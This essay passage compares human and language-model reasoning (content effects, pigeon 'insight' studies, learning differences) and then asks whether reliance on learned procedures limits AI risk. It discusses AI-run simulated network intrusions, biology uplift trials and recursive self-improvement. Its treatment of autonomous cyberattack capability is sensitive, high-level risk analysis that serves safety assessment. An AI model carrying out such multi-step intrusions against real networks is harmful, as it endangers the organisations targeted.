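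In one task, people and models judged whether arguments were valid. For example, "All dogs are animals, some animals bark, so some dogs bark" is invalid, because if seals were the only animals that barked, the premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false. The flaw is much easier to see when "bark" is replaced with "lay eggs", though the form is the same. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

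Another task uses four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The right cards are D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people often pick the 3 instead of the 7. They find the task easier when the cards represent customers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Realistic rules clearly helped the people and three of the five models, and the other two models showed a weaker trend.

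The larger models, however, did better than people on the card task and made different mistakes. On very simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both were usually right whatever the content. All of these models are now several generations old.

Lampinen and colleagues also cite a study in which academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the card problems with arbitrary rules. Mathematicians surely know how to reason about conditional statements, so a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar content shows that a reasoner is unreliable, but not that it lacks a general method.

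Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. This distinction could be used to excuse people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's mistakes as evidence of what it lacks, but *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against discounting errors only for people. It uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the tests can also be unequal, because human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get none.

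### The same mistakes in people and models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that many of people's mistakes are not slips. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The answer is still north, since turning around doesn't change Ali's location. They tested 46 models on the questions and also analyzed the answers of 142 people, who each saw 55 of them.

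People were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On compass questions like this one, they scored 64% for distant places such as cities and 58% for nearby objects such as paintings. Some differences were much larger. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew in that situation.

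The stew result may reflect how people read the question more than how they reason. Stories rarely mention a stove for no reason, and stew is usually cooked on one, so people may have assumed that the stew was being heated. The same doubt applies to the models' answers to the riddles without a trick.

Still, the mistakes were not random. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, and they sometimes defended them in writing. Many of the same questions were also hard for models. The closest match to people was a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights. It was right 61% of the time, and its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of question type and format.

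To find out why, the researchers examined the models' attention heads, parts of the attention layers (the paper also calls them neurons). They replaced a head's activity on one question with its activity on a slightly different question, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. The substitute question changed either the content, such as a mountain instead of a painting, which should make no difference, or the relation, such as south instead of north, which should make a difference. A head is content-sensitive if changing the content affects its contribution more than changing the relation does.

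Gemma's answers became much less like people's when the researchers switched off its most content-sensitive attention heads. Switching off the heads most sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off random heads. The pattern also held when the researchers combined the results of 15 models. The researchers conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning about causes, responding to all the details of a situation and not just its abstract structure.

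The experiment is good evidence that content-sensitive heads help produce the models' humanlike answers. But these heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may disrupt all the later layers. Removing them also reduced accuracy more than removing other heads did. The answers may therefore have become less humanlike partly because removing these heads damaged the models in general.

The conclusion about people is less certain because nobody can switch off parts of a person's brain in the same way, and because different processes can lead to the same mistake, as in the example of 9 - 4 * 7. Models also learn from what people write, so they could pick up human mistakes without the process behind them.

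The strongest models in the study resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87% of the time, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. In the riddle study, by contrast, people beat eight of the nine models on the altered riddles. These differences make it unwise to rest the parity argument on people and models sharing a mechanism. A shared mechanism isn't necessary anyway, because the argument is only that a method's origin does not disqualify its user from reasoning.

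### Parity could also count against people

Studdiford and Lupyan say that if sensitivity to content showed that models don't really reason, the same standard would lead to the dubious conclusion that people don't either. But someone could accept that conclusion, since denying that either reasons also treats them equally. On this view, people mostly match patterns in daily life and reason only occasionally, such as when they work through a proof on paper.

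This position is coherent, and the researchers offer some support for it. They observe that people often need diagrams or pen-and-paper methods to succeed at formal logic and arithmetic. They also point out that a person who makes the mistake about the painting can recognize it on reflection, so people are not limited to pattern matching.

However, if careful work with formal methods is the best example of human reasoning, then reasoning does not require a new procedure, because methods such as long division and proof by contradiction are the ones that people most obviously learned from others. A sceptic who also rejects this example would have to say that almost nobody ever reasons.

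### Pigeons that had learned the parts

Psychologists had a similar dispute about animals. In 1917, Wolfgang Köhler reported that a chimpanzee failed to reach a banana by jumping, paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved a box toward it and used the box to reach it. Köhler attributed such solutions to insight, but little was known about what his chimpanzees had already learned about boxes.

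Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, gave a similar problem to 11 pigeons whose relevant training they controlled. They taught some of the birds to push a box toward a green spot and, separately, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a small toy banana hanging above it. They never rewarded these birds for pushing the box toward the banana.

For the test, the researchers hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and left out the target spot. The first three birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Of the birds that had missed part of the training, two that had never learned to push left the box where it was, and two that had never learned to climb did not reach the banana. Two more that had learned to push, but not toward a target, pushed the box around aimlessly. Epstein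 (1987) later reported in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* that a bird had combined four separately learned skills, including opening a door.

Epstein and colleagues called the successful performances "genuinely novel". In the terms used here, the birds combined learned procedures in a new way. But the researchers also explained the performances by ordinary learning. The birds had generalized from the spot to the banana, and once the box was under the banana, they saw the scene in which they had learned to climb. Readers could therefore cite the experiment as evidence either that pigeons have insight or that apparent insight needs no reasoning.

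Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested these explanations. After repeating the original result with two birds, they trained birds to push two boxes equally often. One box had a flat top, and the other had protrusions that made it almost impossible to stand on. A bird that understood what the box was for should have pushed only the flat one toward the banana.

One bird pushed both boxes around and never reached the banana. Another reached it in all three tests, but in two of them it spent much of its time moving the useless box, even though later training showed that it could tell the boxes apart. With only the flat box present, it solved the problem in 24 seconds. A third bird did very little. Cook and Fowler conclude that the birds were chaining learned behaviors without understanding how the box would help. The study tested only three birds, but its design is instructive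 because it created a situation in which chaining and understanding predicted different behavior. This was necessary because the birds had learned the parts under either explanation.

The same test would work for a person who pushes a chair under a lamp to change the bulb. She learned to push things and climb on them long ago. If she picks a sturdy chair over a broken one, that choice is better evidence that she understands the task than where she learned those skills.

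### Differences in learning and in reasoning

Critics of the parity argument can accept that people use learned methods and still point to important differences between people and models. For example, people learn from far less data. Someone hearing or reading 200 words a minute for eight hours a day would take in about 700 million words in 20 years. Olmo 3's pretraining data contained more than 8,000 times as many tokens.

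Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and three models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. The learners saw only statements about neighbors in the ranking, with the two names always in the same order. People took about ten rounds to get 90% of these statements right. Models took 35 rounds when fine-tuned on the statements, but no more than two when the statements were in the prompt.

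The test then reversed the names or asked about people further apart in the ranking. Human participants got 90% or 86% right, depending on how well the ranking fitted their expectations, and the fine-tuned models got 79% or 73%. With the names reversed, the fine-tuned models did no better than chance. The comparison somewhat favors the human participants, because the researchers excluded the 18 of 72 who had not learned the statements well enough.

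Much of this gap is a difference in learning. The same models did better when the statements were in the prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning had stored the facts in a form that was hard to use. But the most successful people had combined the separate statements into a single ranking without being told to, which is itself a kind of reasoning. The models did not do this on their own, though they could use a ranking that the researchers supplied. So slow learning can be partly a result of poor reasoning during training. A model that learned slowly may still be reasoning when it later applies what it learned, just as a pupil who needed a hundred examples of long division can still reason through the next problem.

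Critics can also say that people can use unfamiliar formal systems. Someone can read the rules of a new board game, or of arithmetic in base 9, and apply them at once, whatever the pieces or symbols are called. If models could only use systems they had practiced, that would be a difference in reasoning, because it would affect how they handle a problem even when given all the rules.

People are worse at this than the argument implies, as the mathematicians' results with the cards show. Models struggled with base 9 in 2023, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Researchers can measure any remaining difference by giving people and models the same new rules, without needing to know where either learned to follow rules.

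The most fundamental reply is that people invented these procedures. Pupils learn addition from others, but the first people to add had no one to teach them. Models learned from texts that record such inventions, so the first premise of the parity argument describes individual people better than it describes humanity.

People have invented new procedures, while none of the results discussed so far clearly shows a model doing so. This is hard to judge, for people as well as models, because it is hard to decide which steps are basic. The difference in achievement may reflect a difference in ability, but humanity had thousands of years and a great many people to invent its methods, and most of those people never invented one. If a single act of reasoning required a new procedure, the students who solved the tumor problem with the help of the story would not have been reasoning, and neither would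 a mathematician who proves a new theorem by standard methods.

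## Would dependence on learned procedures limit the risks from advanced AI?

Some people find it reassuring that no model has clearly invented a procedure. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model can only apply and extend the methods in its training data.
2. A dangerous ability that nobody put there would need a method that the data do not contain.
3. Therefore, a model cannot develop such an ability.

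The conclusion that the risks are small also depends on the premise that serious harm requires an ability of this kind. This premise is much more plausible for some risks than for others.

### Who has made the argument

The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) announced a study of emergent abilities, which appear in larger models that were not trained for them. After thousands of experiments, the researchers attributed these abilities to memory, skill with language, and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. The announcement described language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It quoted Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, as saying that a model will not do something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous".

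He also acknowledged that people can misuse models for fraud and fake news. Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, added that the results do not mean AI poses no threat. Her university's announcement, TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), is more cautious in its headline, where independent, complex thinking is "not (yet) possible after all".

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, developed the idea into a general account of language models. They give the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model completes with 12. The most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" is surely 11, so the model must have used the examples to find the rule, which is to add one to the sum. They call this "context-directed extrapolation", in which the model uses the prompt to select relevant patterns from its training data and then extends them. They infer that a model's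 abilities are predictable and controllable and will not grow indefinitely with more training. They also argue that a model cannot gain agency through in-context learning, because it can only do what the user's examples demonstrate.

Even if this account is right, models may still be unpredictable. Suppose a model has learned 100 methods and can chain any six of them. That makes 10¹² possible chains, far more than anyone could test, and some may do things that no one expected. User control doesn't prevent misuse either, since a malicious user can ask for something harmful. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that their work does not cover agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal over many steps), which is where much of the current evidence about risk comes from. They also do not claim that all future AI is harmless.

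Others have made narrower versions of the argument, which concern how soon advanced AI will arrive and don't address how much harm less capable systems could do. In *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, a funding proposal from the team behind the soft contamination study, Leech writes that if models generalize less than people thought, we should expect less progress on tasks such as research. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a page on the Alignment Forum, says that dangerous AI is at least one breakthrough away if language models cannot reason generally and neither scale nor additional software fixes this.

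### Cyberattacks made of familiar steps

An attacker can break into most companies' networks without inventing a new method, because those networks have weaknesses of known kinds that known methods exploit. A model might also find a specific weakness that nobody had noticed by following a known procedure.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of familiar kinds of steps, grouped into nine milestones, such as stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another.

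In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

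A small gain in reliability can make a large difference in a long attack. If a model had one try at each of the 32 steps and was equally likely to succeed at every step, it would need a 96.3% success rate per step to complete the attack in 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to complete it in 60%. Real models can retry, and some steps are harder than others, but the calculation shows how an attacker could double its success rate without learning any new method.

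AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found that each tenfold increase in the computing a model uses during an attack adds roughly the same amount of progress. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to a target.

Earlier in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, it described failures such as running irrelevant commands, losing track of the situation and failing to recover from simple errors. None of these is a failure to invent a method, and AISI's later results suggest that models are overcoming them.

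The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, the models faced no penalty for triggering alerts, and AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A skilled defender might force an attacker to improvise, which would make novelty matter more. But many targets are weakly defended, and attackers can choose those.

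These results are also evidence against calling models predictable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models substantially exceeded that trend.

Fraud needs even less novelty than a cyberattack. If a familiar trick works on one person in 1,000, a fraudster who contacts 10,000 people will deceive about ten of them, and one who uses a model to contact ten million will deceive about 10,000. The University of Bath acknowledged this sort of risk in its announcement while describing models as safe, so "safe" there can only mean safe from unexpected abilities.

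### What the biology trial tested

Biology may look like better evidence for the reassuring argument. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and nobody taught the participants the methods.

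Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but these differences were not significant either. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

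The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they found, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

The models gave at most modest help even though the methods were already in the scientific literature and they did not have to invent anything, so none of this shows that a lack of novelty protects us. Hong and colleagues point to tacit knowledge as an explanation, meaning the hands-on skill that people find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often suggested wrong materials for one of the tasks, and beginners may not have known enough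 to notice.

Models could reduce those obstacles without inventing a procedure, for example by becoming more accurate or better at teaching practical skills. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating its results as an estimate of the worst case. It tested beginners, so it doesn't show how much a model would help someone with laboratory training.

The reassuring argument is stronger for a weapon unlike any that exists, because its designer would need at least a new combination of known methods and perhaps a new procedure. AI-produced discoveries in mathematics show that models can sometimes find new combinations, but a computer can check a proof, while a weapon's designer would have to test the design in the physical world. Some of the protection therefore comes from the cost and difficulty of those tests rather than from dependence on learned procedures.

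### Automating AI research

If AI systems could do most of the work of improving AI, progress might speed up until safety measures could not keep pace. Dependence on learned procedures might not prevent this, because a lot of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and adjusting known methods to use less computing power, rather than coming up with new ideas.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a feedback loop would sustain an acceleration without more people or computing. Better AI increases the effective amount of research, more research produces more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three effects exceeds 1:

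(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. They set the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition holds if one extra point increases research effort by about 15% (1 / 6.5).

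To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out, studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but that the effect of each point is growing. Their calculation therefore suggests that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they do not rule out that it soon will.

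This condition doesn't require a new procedure. The product can exceed 1 if known methods increase research effort enough. Limited novelty would matter if the remaining improvements increasingly depended on ideas that models could not produce. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process uses, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless someone improved the other process.

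Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will get much better at narrow, easily checked improvements before it can make major breakthroughs or develop what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise argues that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence. However, a narrow system might happen to find a method with wider uses, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. Models also show some signs of improving at judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

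A self-improvement loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still contribute to risk. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without becoming self-amplifying, for instance if companies keep adding computing power and researchers. Leech's inference that weak generalization means slower research is therefore reasonable as a claim about one cause of progress, but it gives little assurance about the overall pace.

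### Chan's reply to claims of fundamental limits

The reassuring argument assumes that models will continue to depend on learned procedures and that this will keep them from doing much that is new. In June 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, criticized this kind of assumption in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. He was responding to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper in which Apple researchers found that models' accuracy collapsed on larger versions of certain puzzles.

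One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. When Chan repeated the test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing every move would take too many tokens. It described the correct algorithm, then gave a wrong answer without working through the moves. It could also write a program that solved the puzzle. Chan concludes that the model had failed to carry out thousands of steps by hand, which is different from being unable to reason. He adds that people should judge the whole system, including the model's tools.

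More generally, he argues that any agent with limited time and computing power relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb, that worked before. The important question is how far those heuristics generalize to the tasks we care about. For the risks considered here, testing models on cyberattacks or AI research is much more informative than testing them on a children's puzzle.

Chan acknowledges that language models could hit limits, since developers might run out of computing power, data or sufficiently varied tasks for reinforcement learning. But he asks anyone who claims a fundamental limit to support the claim with a proof or a strong empirical trend, and to explain why researchers will not overcome the limit. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues don't meet this standard. Much of their evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4, which failed on Blocks World problems with disguised names. They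 say that similar weaknesses persist in the first models trained to write long chains of thought, but this doesn't show that the weaknesses are permanent.

### Can a model add to its own training data?

The reassuring argument assumes that people supply the training data, but in reinforcement learning a model also learns from its own attempts. Whether learning from these attempts helps depends on how developers select them.

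Suppose a model gives each output y a probability p(y), and developers train it on a random sample of everything it writes. Training on y changes the weights in the direction ∇log p(y), so the average direction is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

When a model trains on its own unfiltered outputs, it has nothing to learn from them on average. The probabilities of all possible outputs always add up to 1, so the adjustments cancel out. A checker that keeps only the correct outputs adds new information. The average adjustment then becomes the gradient of the model's probability of success, so training makes success more likely.

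This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten solutions to learn from, but if it succeeds once in a trillion, there will almost certainly be none. After training on problems it can barely solve, though, the model may occasionally solve harder ones and learn from those too. The experiments on skill composition suggest that such training can teach a model to combine procedures in new ways, but they did not show a model inventing a procedure.

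Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning changes little, because it only guides a model more effectively through what it has already learned. They point to studies in which a wrong chain of thought still improved the answer. Those studies examine what the written steps do in a model that is already trained, so they don't show how much a model can learn from many rounds of trying problems and having its attempts checked. They also count patterns learned in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, as part of what a model extrapolates from. That makes their main claim easier to defend but weakens its link to safety. A model could depend entirely on its training data, in this sense, and still acquire an ability that no person put there.

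The paper accepts that a model trained specifically for chess can outperform people, and denies only that this would demonstrate general reasoning. That concession matters a lot for safety, because a model that outperformed people at breaking into networks would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else.

This kind of training can probably take a model further when developers can easily check its attempts. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded. Checking a laboratory procedure can take days or weeks, and a new approach to AI may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works. Programming and cyberattacks may therefore be the first areas where models go beyond the methods people gave them, and the known methods in these areas are already enough to cause harm.
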